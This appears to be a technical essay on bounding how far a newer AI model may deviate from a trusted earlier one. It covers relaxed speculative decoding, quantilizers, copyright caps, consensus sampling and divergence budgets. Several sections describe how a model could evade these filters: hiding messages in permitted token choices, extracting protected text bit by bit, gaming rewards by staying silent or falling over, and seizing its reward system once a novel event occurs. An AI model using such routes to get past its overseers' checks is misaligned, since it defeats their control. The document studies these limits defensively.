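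Leviathan and colleagues proposed a different relaxation that keeps the comparison between models. They multiply q by a lenience factor ℓ between 0 and 1, so the verifier accepts a token with probability min(1, p/(ℓq)). No token can then appear with probability above p/ℓ. With a factor of one tenth, a token that the earlier model would write once in a million times appears at most once in 100,000. They justified some slack by noting that even two models with the same design and training data would not agree exactly. On translation, a factor of one half raised acceptance from 62% to 71%, and one tenth raised it to 84%. The method sets no matching lower limit, so common tokens can become rarer and the outputs less varied.

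The rules have very different effects on the three colours.

| Rule | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lenience factor 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lenience factor 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Typical acceptance, ε = 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical acceptance, ε = 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the cutoff for typical acceptance drops from just above the probability of green and blue to just below it, the rule goes from forbidding both colours to accepting everything the later model drafts. Lenience changes gradually, and at a factor of 0.3 it also accepts everything, because no colour is more than 3.33 times as likely under the later model as under the earlier one. The important difference appears when the later model drafts only blue. Typical acceptance with a cutoff of 0.09 then produces only blue, while a lenience factor of 0.3 limits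 blue to one word in three. Lenience limits the increase in probability for each token, but these increases multiply over a text. With a factor of one half, a text of twelve blues can become 4,096 times as likely as under the earlier model.

### Measuring what relaxed rules let through

Early results suggested that typical acceptance reduces quality little. *Hydra* (Ankner, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) tested values of ε from 0.05 to 0.25 on writing and role-play prompts, with a language model grading the answers. At 0.15, its best drafter matched the quality of ordinary sampling from the verifier, but two simpler drafters did not match it at any setting. The best drafter was a small addition to the verifier, trained to imitate the verifier's predictions, so there was little disagreement for the rule to accept.

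*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026), an analysis from July 2026, derives what the relaxed rules actually sample from. Under a set-membership rule, the output follows the drafter's distribution, restricted to the allowed set and rescaled:

probability of v = q(v) / Σ q(u), with the sum over all allowed tokens u.

The earlier model's probabilities determine which tokens are in the set and have no influence on the choice among them.

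The analysis also explains why the loss of accuracy from following the drafter had seemed small. Previous studies compared set-membership rules with a verifier that sampled from its full distribution, but discarding improbable tokens often improves accuracy by itself, which hid the loss. A fair comparison uses a verifier that discards the same tokens and then chooses among the rest by its own probabilities. Compared with that verifier, SpecCascade lost 0.38 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.67 points on the much harder AIME competition. One year's AIME has only thirty problems, so the second gap may amount to two problems, but other tests also show a loss. In a system that drafts a tree of possible continuations, typical acceptance averaged 69.8% on mathematics problems, compared with 76.1% for the fair baseline. On multilingual exam questions it averaged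 27.9%, compared with 36.7%.

If the set of accepted tokens is strict enough, the solve rate falls only slightly. On programming problems, it was 74.9% when the rule accepted only tokens at least half as probable as the top one, compared with 75.7% for exact verification. At most positions such a set probably contains only one token, so the drafter has no alternatives to choose from.

Lenience did much better than blending the two models' probabilities in fixed proportions. To find out why, the researchers tested its two parts separately: a cap on tokens that the drafter greatly overrates, and an adjustment to tokens that the drafter underrates. With the cap alone, the system solved 75.1% to 75.9% of the same programming problems across four settings, about the same as with exact verification. With the adjustment alone, and blending elsewhere, it solved 50.3% to 66.1%. The cap let through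 few additional tokens, about 5.6 per step instead of 5.4.

In all these experiments, a weak model drafted and a strong one verified; the main pair had half a billion and 72 billion parameters. "Preserving quality" therefore means staying close to the verifier. If the later, stronger model drafted and the earlier one verified, a cap that keeps the output close to the verifier would probably also keep accuracy close to the earlier model's. The distortion that lowered accuracy in these experiments would then tend to raise it. A developer might see good results on difficult problems and conclude that the filter does not reduce performance, when the results actually measure how much of the later model is getting past the filter.

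Task scores can also miss the behaviour that matters most. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that relaxed rules reduced the verifier's resistance to attacks much faster than its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

*Revisiting Lossy Verification* also tests a trained judge that selects which disagreements to overlook. Its training data label a drafted token as unimportant if the verifier, continuing from that token, still reaches the same final answer. On mathematics, the judge sometimes did better than exact verification, but its reliability depended heavily on its training data. The system averaged 83.1% on the mathematics test when those data were nine parts mathematics to one part programming, and 64.5% when the proportions were reversed. Under the rule about earlier models, such a judge would protect the earlier model's answers but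 let the later model vary the wording. This would keep out most of the later model's improvement and still leave room for a hidden message.

### A filter that accepts any plausible token

In the simplest version, a developer might let the later model write and block any token that is implausible under the earlier model. A text that passes this set-membership rule is one the earlier model could have written with a sampler that discards the same tokens. This is the weakest meaning of "would have produced", that the text is possible, though truncation makes it somewhat stricter.

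The later model can choose freely among the allowed tokens. If two tokens are plausible at a tenth of the positions in a 1,000-token answer, it can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ answers, or about 10³⁰. A few of these choices may be enough to make a large difference, as the improvement from Zhang, Lu and colleagues' token substitutions showed. A filter would have prevented that improvement only where the replacement tokens were implausible under the base model.

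The same freedom covers choices that the rule was meant to prevent. If the earlier model holds a random tenth of payments for review, a filter with a cutoff below 10% accepts both "approve" and "hold" for every payment, so the later model can decide all of them without having a word blocked. A lenience factor of one half would let the later model hold any payment at most 20% of the time. It could still approve every payment it chose, because approving is at most 1.11 times as likely under the later model as under the earlier one. That pattern would show up only in the running ratio, multiplied across payments, and only after enough of them.

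## What does a cap on the likelihood ratio guarantee?

A developer could use the later model only to choose among answers written by the earlier model. The earlier model writes a million answers to a prompt, the later model scores them, and the developer releases the one with the highest score. The resulting policy can still be very different from the earlier model's, even though the earlier model wrote every released answer. Suppose the earlier model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million attempts, and the later model always scores that kind highest. The system will then release such an answer 63% of the time, which is the chance that at least one appears in a million drafts.

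### Choosing among a million drafts

This procedure is best-of-N sampling, which automatically caps the likelihood ratio. It can return an answer y only if y is among the N drafts, and the chance of that is at most N × p(y), where p(y) is the earlier model's probability of y. So no answer or event is more than N times as likely as it was under the earlier model. With a million drafts, the max-divergence is at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

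The KL divergence is slightly smaller. Give each possible answer a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. The percentile of a single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of N drafts has density N × u^(N−1), which is also the likelihood ratio. The average of ln u for the best draft is −1/N, so the average log ratio is

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 12.8 nats for a million drafts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a whole family of measures, the Rényi divergences, that lie between these two. The one of order 2, for example, is at most 13.1 nats.

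Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the earlier model refuses one payment in five and the later model always prefers refusal, the best of a million drafts is practically always a refusal. Refusals then become five times as likely, and the KL divergence is ln 5, or 1.6 nats, far below the formula's 12.8. The formula is nearly exact when drafts hardly ever repeat, as with most long texts.

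The two divergences are close here because selection affects nearly every output. The later model that occasionally writes twelve blues has the same max-divergence, 13.8 nats, but a KL divergence close to zero.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) uses the permitted ratio more efficiently. It takes a base distribution (here the earlier model's), a score for every output, and a fraction f.

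1. Rank all possible outputs by score.
2. Keep the best ones, stopping when their combined probability under the earlier model reaches f.
3. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to the earlier model's probabilities.

An output that survives has probability p(y)/f, and every other output has probability zero. (The output on the boundary may get a little less than p(y)/f, to make the total come out at one.) Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the proof. For any event E, adding up the probabilities of its outputs gives

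q(E) ≤ p(E)/f.

If E is the set of harmful outputs and f is 0.1, harm becomes at most ten times as likely. The inequality holds for every set, so nobody has to know which outputs belong to E. It also holds for expected costs, as long as no cost is negative. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times the expected cost of the base distribution.

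No policy with the same cap has a higher expected score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives the best outputs as much probability as the cap allows. With a cap of 1,000, its output lies on average 0.05% from the top of the ranking, compared with 0.1% for best-of-1,000, which has the same cap.

The inequality limits success as well as harm. If the earlier model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a system with a cap of 100 solves it at most 1% of the time, however capable the later model is. A cap high enough to make a rare success common would also let an equally rare harm become common. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches a similar conclusion, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. The post also points out that quantilizing takes a lot of computation. In the simple version, which draws many samples and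 keeps the best, a cap of 1,000 requires 1,000 samples per answer, which provide only about ten bits of selection.

### When the earlier model is not safe enough

A cap multiplies the earlier model's risk, so the guarantee depends on how small that risk is.

| Risk per answer under the earlier model | Limit with a cap of 10 | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
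| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | no guarantee |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | no guarantee |

These limits are worst cases, but a later model can reach them by giving the harmful outputs the highest scores. If the earlier model's risk and f are both one in a million, the quantilizer then produces only harmful outputs. This could happen without malice if a flaw in the score ranks harmful outputs highest.

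The earlier model's record limits how large the cap can be. If the model has given three million answers without doing a certain kind of harm, an examiner can be 95% confident that its risk per answer is below one in a million. Under a cap of 1,000, one answer may carry as much risk as 1,000 of the earlier model's. This is easy to see for best-of-1,000, because releasing one draft can't do more harm than releasing all 1,000. The record of three million answers therefore gives only as much assurance as about 3,000 harmless answers from the capped system would. The record also has to come from similar prompts, and people must have been able to notice the harm if it occurred.

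Counting harms and benefits together can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose half of the earlier model's answers have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the average net harm is zero. A quantilizer that keeps the top half may keep exactly the harmful answers. Its expected harm is then 100, but the guarantee would limit it to twice the average, which is zero. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

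Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot that should have hopped forwards was rewarded for leaning forwards. Agents trained only to maximise the flawed score did so by falling over, or by similar tricks, and the quantilizers did better at the real task in all three games. A quantilizer using the top 1% of recorded games also clearly beat plain imitation of human players at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the policy in the theorem.

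### Near access-freeness

Best-of-N and quantilizers have a cap because they choose among the earlier model's outputs. When the later model writes its own text, the developer has to impose the cap, and researchers have worked out how to do this for copyright. In copying cases, courts consider whether the defendant had access to the work and whether the two works are substantially similar. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) turns this test into a comparison with a model that never had access to the work.

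For each protected work C, choose a safe model that learned without C. A model q is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every such work,

max over y of log₂ [q(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)] ≤ k.

The left side is the max-divergence, measured in bits. If E is the event that the output is substantially similar to C, it follows that

q(E | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(E | x).

Vyas and colleagues mention that one way to get a safe model is to train it only on data from before the work existed. An earlier model trained this way could therefore serve as the standard. Even a safe model will copy out a work that the prompt contains, so q may too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, because a word processor doesn't infringe copyright when someone pastes a text into it.

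Their procedure enforces the cap by drawing an output from q and releasing it if the ratio is at most 2ᵏ. Otherwise, it draws again. As with single tokens, redrawing loosens the cap. If a share ν of the draws passes, the cap becomes 2ᵏ/ν. With a limit of 100 and a pass rate of 1%, for example, an output can become 10,000 times as likely as under the safe model. A developer can avoid this by replacing each rejected output with a fresh one from the earlier model. The replacements add at most p(y) to the probability of y, so the cap rises only from 100 to 101.

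Vyas and colleagues tested the procedure on an image model trained on small photographs. They added copies of two pictures, which stood in for protected works and made up about 2% of the training data. The ordinary model reproduced both. With k at 500 bits, the procedure rejected 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 released images copied either picture. They estimate that a model without access would produce any one picture exactly with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so even after multiplying by the 2⁵⁰⁰ that the cap allows, the limit for an exact copy is below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

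The same cap would not prevent most of the harms that a rule about earlier models is meant to prevent. A harm that the earlier model produces once in a million answers has a surprisal of about 20 bits, so a cap of 20 bits or more would allow it in every answer. Near access-freeness works with large caps only because accidentally copying a long work is so improbable.

The language results are similar. Vyas and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of a text collection and combined them by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each token, then rescaling. For the larger pair of models, the cap averaged 7% of the entropy per token. The remaining entropy still makes a long accidental copy extremely improbable. But over 1,000 tokens the caps add up to more than 200 bits, which is enough to allow almost any short decision by the combined model.

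### How a capped model can still copy

Taking the smaller of two models' probabilities for each output can remove memorised works completely. In an example from Vyas and colleagues, each model recites its own memorised work half the time and otherwise writes the same varied text as the other model. Because neither model recites the other's work, the smaller probability is zero for both works. After rescaling, only the varied text remains, at twice its original probability, so the cap is one bit.

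*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2026) showed that the same construction can reproduce a work word for word. In its example, training also builds a lookup table that maps descriptions of the works to the works. When a prompt matches a description, the model always returns the corresponding work.

Suppose one of the two models has a children's book in its table and the other doesn't. A user describes the book's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, without quoting a word. The model with the table entry gives the book probability 1 and everything else 0. The other model gives the book perhaps 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, as it would any long text it had never seen. Only the book has a nonzero probability under both models, so rescaling raises its probability from 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ to 1.

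This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because their k can differ between prompts. For this prompt, k is about 1,660 bits, which rules out nothing. The guarantee can therefore be empty for a prompt that depends on the training data.

Fixing k in advance for all prompts doesn't solve the problem either, as Cohen proves with a model that outputs single bits. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss. The other model answers prompt j with the j-th bit of its training data. Each answer is at most twice as likely as under the safe model, so k is 1. A protected text of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits, so a user can get all of it with 8,000 prompts. The safe model would give the same 8,000 answers with a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰.

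A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time instead of 50%. If the user asks each question about 5,400 times and takes the majority answer, the chance that any given bit is wrong falls below one in a million.

The cap fails because it applies to each answer separately. An examiner who tracks the cumulative likelihood ratio across answers would quickly stop the model with k = 1, since the ratio doubles with every answer and passes 100 at the seventh. The examiner would need to track it across all of a user's conversations, and across users who might pool their answers.

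Cohen built these models to prove a point about the definition, and he accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. He also describes experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who attacked an image model protected by a similar filter. With a picture's original caption as the prompt, 0.40% of single outputs infringed. When the attacker sampled repeatedly and kept the output most like the picture, the rate rose to 13.64%. With specially optimised prompts, the two rates were 8.52% and 77.36%. Repeated sampling of this kind is best-of-N on the filtered model, and it multiplies the risk the filter leaves. Li and colleagues' filter released a fixed share of outputs instead of applying a fixed limit, so the results don't strictly apply to the original procedure.

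Cohen's alternative compares what a user produces after working with the model for as long as necessary with what the same user would have produced using a model that had never seen the protected work. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single item can change the probability of ending up with a particular model, can provide this guarantee if no more than one item in the training data derives from any protected work. Because the limit applies to the model and not to its answers, it doesn't weaken as the user asks more questions.

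### Consensus sampling

The lookup-table model depends on rescaling. When two models' distributions barely overlap, rescaling raises the little probability they share until it sums to one. The consensus sampling method of Kalai and colleagues avoids this by sometimes giving no answer. With two models, each round goes as follows.

1. Toss a coin to choose one of the models, and draw an output y from it.
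2. Release y with a probability equal to the smaller of p(y) and q(y) divided by their average.
3. If y is not released, start another round. After R unsuccessful rounds, abstain.

In the three-colour language, the two probabilities of red average 0.567 and the smaller is 0.333, so a red draw has a 59% chance of release. A green or blue draw has a 46% chance.

| | Red | Green | Blue | No answer |
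|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Later model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Consensus, one round | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Consensus, five rounds | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In a single round, the chance of releasing y is the smaller of the two probabilities. Over R rounds, it is at most R times that. The risk of any harmful event is therefore at most R times its risk under the safer model, and the examiner doesn't have to know which model is safer. For example, the chance of producing the twelve blues in five rounds is at most five in a trillion.

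Kalai and colleagues also express the guarantee as a limit on what a malicious model can communicate. Suppose the earlier model is sound and the later one malicious. The results are the same as if the earlier model wrote R drafts and the later model either picked one or refused them all. The later model can influence the output only by choosing among these R + 1 options, which conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 2.6 bits for five rounds. Like near access-freeness, this limit applies to each prompt separately, so repeated use can leak more.

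One test of consensus sampling used three sources, two of them assumed sound, on 30 prompts for pictures. Two sources were ordinary runs of the same image model, while the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden numbers could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy because the two sound sources had identical distributions and the third gave the ordinary pictures zero probability.

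Consensus does not protect against faults that the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, whereas some jailbreaks work on many models. An earlier and a later model from the same company probably share more faults than two models from different developers.

### When two models hardly overlap

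How often the method abstains depends on the models' overlap, which is the sum, over all outputs y, of the smaller of p(y) and q(y). For two models with overlap Z, the method abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. The overlap is 53% for a single colour, but it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

| Length of text in words | Overlap | Rounds needed to answer at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
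| 1 | 53% | 1 |
| 10 | 11% | 6 |
| 100 | 1 in 2 million | 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁵⁶ | about 10⁵⁶ |

The number of rounds is also the factor by which the risk may rise. For texts of 100 words, the developer must either almost never get an answer or accept a guarantee more than a million times weaker. Kalai and colleagues prove that any procedure that abstains less often has a larger worst-case risk factor, so a better algorithm cannot avoid this choice.

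Real models may overlap more than the colours suggest. The colours are independent, so every word adds new disagreement. A language model given half a page in one style of punctuation will usually continue in that style, even if it would have chosen another itself. However, Kalai and colleagues cite the language experiments by Vyas and colleagues as evidence that overlap can be very small even between models trained by the same method.

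The two models' outputs overlap much more when answers are short and constrained. If the earlier model approves a payment with probability 0.90 and the later one with probability 0.99, their overlap is 0.90 + 0.01, or 91%, and a single round abstains only 9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also expect substantial overlap for chemical formulas and factual identifications. A developer could therefore apply the method to an agent's final decision and leave out the long reasoning before it. But the reasoning may influence people or other programs that read it, and the cap wouldn't cover that influence.

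Kalai and colleagues also suggest ways to make models overlap more, several of which center on a small, less capable model. Larger models could give it short hints or judge whether its finished answer is valid. They could also all target the small model's own distribution restricted to a set V of good answers, such as correct proofs of a theorem.

If the earlier model replaces the small model, this target is a quantilizer that gives every valid answer the same top score. The fraction f is p(V), the earlier model's chance of producing a valid answer. If that model proves the theorem once in a billion attempts, the cap is a billion, which by itself guarantees very little. The actual increase in risk may be far smaller. If a fixed proof checker defines V, and hidden messages are no more common in the earlier model's correct proofs than in its other answers, restricting answers to V doesn't raise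 the risk of a hidden message. But if the later model determines what counts as valid, it can admit only proofs that carry its message, and the risk can rise by the full factor the cap allows.

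## How much can a later model do within a divergence budget?

A limit on KL divergence, or KL budget, is looser than a cap on the likelihood ratio because it restricts only the average log ratio. Developers already do something similar in reinforcement learning, where they often penalize the model for diverging from its starting point. A KL budget applies to a policy as a whole, so it can't be checked on a single text.

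### The price of a rare act

Suppose the earlier model takes a certain harmful act in one answer out of a trillion. If a later model always takes it, the log ratio is always ln 10¹², so the KL divergence is 27.6 nats. If the later model takes the act with probability a and otherwise behaves like the earlier model, which takes it with probability p, the divergence is

KL = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)].

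With a at 1%, the divergence is 0.22 nats. The later model takes the act ten billion times as often as the earlier model did, but the divergence is less than a hundredth of what it would be if the later model took the act every time. The table shows how often a later model can take such an act if it uses its whole budget on it.

| How often the earlier model takes the act | Budget of 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
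|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.47% | 4.3% | 39% |

With a budget of 1 nat, a billionfold difference in rarity changes the permitted frequency only by a factor of five.

A KL budget is also hard to check by sampling. The examiner can estimate the divergence by drawing answers from the later model and averaging their log ratios. If the later model takes the act 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing it. Every log ratio is then ln 0.99, and the estimate is −0.01 nats when the true divergence is 0.22.

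### Blending a strong model with a weak one

A developer can avoid this estimate by enforcing the budget while the model writes. The forum post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes running a strong model of unknown safety alongside a weaker one that people consider harmless. At each token, a program blends the two distributions, giving the strong model as much weight as the limit allows. In the three-colour language, a limit of 0.1 nats per word gives the later model a weight of 42%, and the blend writes red 60% of the time and green and blue 20% each. If the budget runs out, the weaker model continues alone.

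The post argues that a divergence budget limits the strong model's effect on the world, because the consequences of a text can't diverge more than the text itself does. Its example is a doctor who asks which of two drugs to prescribe. If the weaker model gives each drug equal probability, a strong model that always names the same drug, whether right or wrong, diverges from it by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which a small budget can allow.

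The post's analysis finds that the probability of catastrophe grows in proportion to the allowed divergence, while the benefit may grow only with the square root of the divergence. It concludes that security measures that work against the weaker model may fail against the stronger one. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that no algorithm can exceed the square-root limit when extreme rewards are about as rare as in a normal distribution. With normally distributed rewards, a budget of 2 nats can raise the average by 2 standard deviations, and 8 nats can raise it by 4. The same increase in budget raises the permitted frequency of the one-in-a-trillion act from 8% to 31%.

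These figures are a reason to spread small budgets over many answers. If the developer divides 8 nats equally among 100 answers, each can gain 0.4 standard deviations, for a total of 40 instead of 4. The chance that the act occurs at least once stays at about 32%. However, spreading the budget also allows more harm of the kind that accumulates in small steps. If the earlier model approves 90% of payments, always approving a chosen payment uses 0.11 nats, so a total budget of 10 nats is enough for 94 such payments.

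A reply to the post objects that logarithms make even huge ratios small. It suggests a cumulative cut instead, which would work like top-p truncation at 0.98 and let the strong model choose freely among the weaker model's remaining actions. The reply claims that the strong model then can't take a fatal action if the weaker model never gives one more than a 1% chance, but this isn't true in general. If the weaker model has 1,000 equally likely actions and one is fatal, the cut keeps 980 of them, probably including the fatal one.

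A cutoff on the probability of each token is weaker still. An act with a probability of one in a trillion can consist of 40 tokens that each have a probability of one half, and all of them would pass. A KL budget would at least count all 40 together, for a total of 27.7 nats.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The square-root limit fails if extreme rewards are common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the original model's rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original model is arbitrarily close to zero.

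The construction raises the probability of a reward above some high threshold t to c/t. Rewards above t then add about c or more to the average. The divergence is roughly c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of a reward above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so a higher threshold achieves the same gain with less divergence.

For example, suppose the earlier model's reward is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so its average is 1.5. Its reward then exceeds a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. A later model whose reward exceeds a million once in 10,000 answers has an average reward of about 150, with a divergence of 0.003 nats from the earlier model. If the earlier model's probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, an average of 100 would require a divergence of at least 94 nats.

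Developers usually train on a score that equals an answer's true value plus some error. If the error has a heavy tail, a policy can get an enormous score from rare, extreme errors while its answers are no better than the original model's. Selecting only answers above a very high score, much as a quantilizer does, can fail in the same way. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

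The theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, including damage. If the damage done by the earlier model's answers had a heavy tail, no KL budget above zero would limit the expected damage. Kwa and colleagues also suggest that a model with a fixed budget would tend to make its errors more severe instead of more frequent. The KL divergence depends mainly on how often the model does something, and hardly at all on how extreme that behavior is.

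Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, programs that score answers during training. On 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, Starling 7B-alpha's scores were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token strings also found little to exploit. Using the best string 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out larger errors.

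A stricter divergence removes much of the problem. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergences of order above 1, which penalise large likelihood ratios more than KL does. They prove that any fixed Rényi budget keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of tails, including many heavy ones. Their class excludes tails like 1/t³, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the average reward in that example stays below 2.9 with a budget of 1 nat at order 2.

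For the one-in-a-trillion act, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Cost of acting 1% of the time | Cost of always acting | Highest frequency with a budget of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 nats | 27.6 nats | 4.3% |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 18.4 nats | 27.6 nats | 1 in 760,000 |
| Max-divergence | 23.0 nats | 27.6 nats | 2.7 in a trillion |

Zhang, Li and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. Common reward models appear to have light tails, so the researchers created heavy ones by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose at first, then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the ratings typically rose and levelled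 off. This supports the theory under artificial conditions but doesn't show how often such tails occur in practice.

### Close to an imitator but far from the person

So far, the earlier model has been the one people trust. In Cohen and colleagues' *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, the trusted party is a person, whom the earlier model only imitates. They ask whether a later model that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the person.

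Limiting a later model's KL divergence from an imitator may not keep it close to whoever the imitator learned from. Suppose a clerk never sends money to an unknown account, while an imitator trained on the clerk's work does so once in 1,000 decisions and otherwise matches the clerk. The divergence of the clerk from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A later model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the clerk is infinite because it sometimes does something the clerk never does. KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which would limit the distance between two points by their distances to a third.

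Ordinary training minimises only the clerk's divergence from the imitator. It penalises the imitator heavily for giving low probability to something the clerk does, but only slightly for giving a little probability to something the clerk never does.

### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how a reward-seeking model could exploit that leftover probability. It concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any level of reward below the best achievable, some policy exceeds that level from then on, and its divergence from the imitator in bits is less than

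Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(s) + d.

K is again the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. U is the reward function, s is a number a program uses to determine when it can stop searching for a good policy, and d is a small constant. The proof has five steps.

1. Each program that might predict the person's actions starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length.
2. Every such program has a modified version, which predicts the same actions until E happens and then follows a policy with a high reward. The modification adds at most Δ bits, so the modified version has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
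3. Until E happens, the two versions make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.
4. When E happens, the modified versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives at least that share of its probability to the high-reward policy.
5. A later model that follows this policy has a likelihood ratio of at most 2^Δ, so its divergence is at most Δ bits.

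Until E happens, the later model can imitate the person, which adds no divergence. If Δ is 40 bits, it then incurs a divergence of 27.7 nats once and can pursue its reward for the rest of its existence. The bound in the last step holds for every sequence of actions, so a max-divergence cap of 40 bits would not prevent this either.

More training data helps very little, because it affects the bound only by gradually making simple events no longer new. The paper compares the simplest unprecedented event in a person's last month with the simplest one in their second month of life. It proves that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a safe budget can grow only extremely slowly. The paper's practical example is self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

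The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward system. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for very capable agents. They acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm and that today's systems are too weak to show the full failure.

### Total variation does worse

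A divergence budget could instead limit total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. But Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, a reward-seeking model makes only reward-maximising actions more likely than they are under the base policy. This holds even if the base policy is the trusted person and not an imitation of them.

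Moving one percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the budget wherever it goes, so the model moves all it can to the actions with the highest reward. With a limit of 1%, one answer in 100 can contain an act that the base policy never takes. A finite KL budget rules this out, because KL divergence is infinite if the model gives any probability to such an act.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

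To see whether a real model behaves like the ideal imitator, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's replies. The teacher's reward was a separate program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each reply sounded. Mixtral was also the base policy from which they measured the teacher's divergence.

Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats. The usual method, a fixed penalty per token, had worked badly. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built the limit into the agent. At each token, the agent chose how much of its remaining budget to use, and the program blended the agent's preferences with Mixtral's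 probabilities accordingly.

The agent learned to stay silent. If the teacher said nothing, the student usually said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral rating of 0.5. Silence was improbable at first, but after a few empty lines Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added very little divergence. The agents used most of their budget in the first few responses. With a budget of 20 nats, they also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and agents with that budget stayed silent less reliably.

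The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the teacher with the larger budget, where Mixtral's budget counts as zero.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

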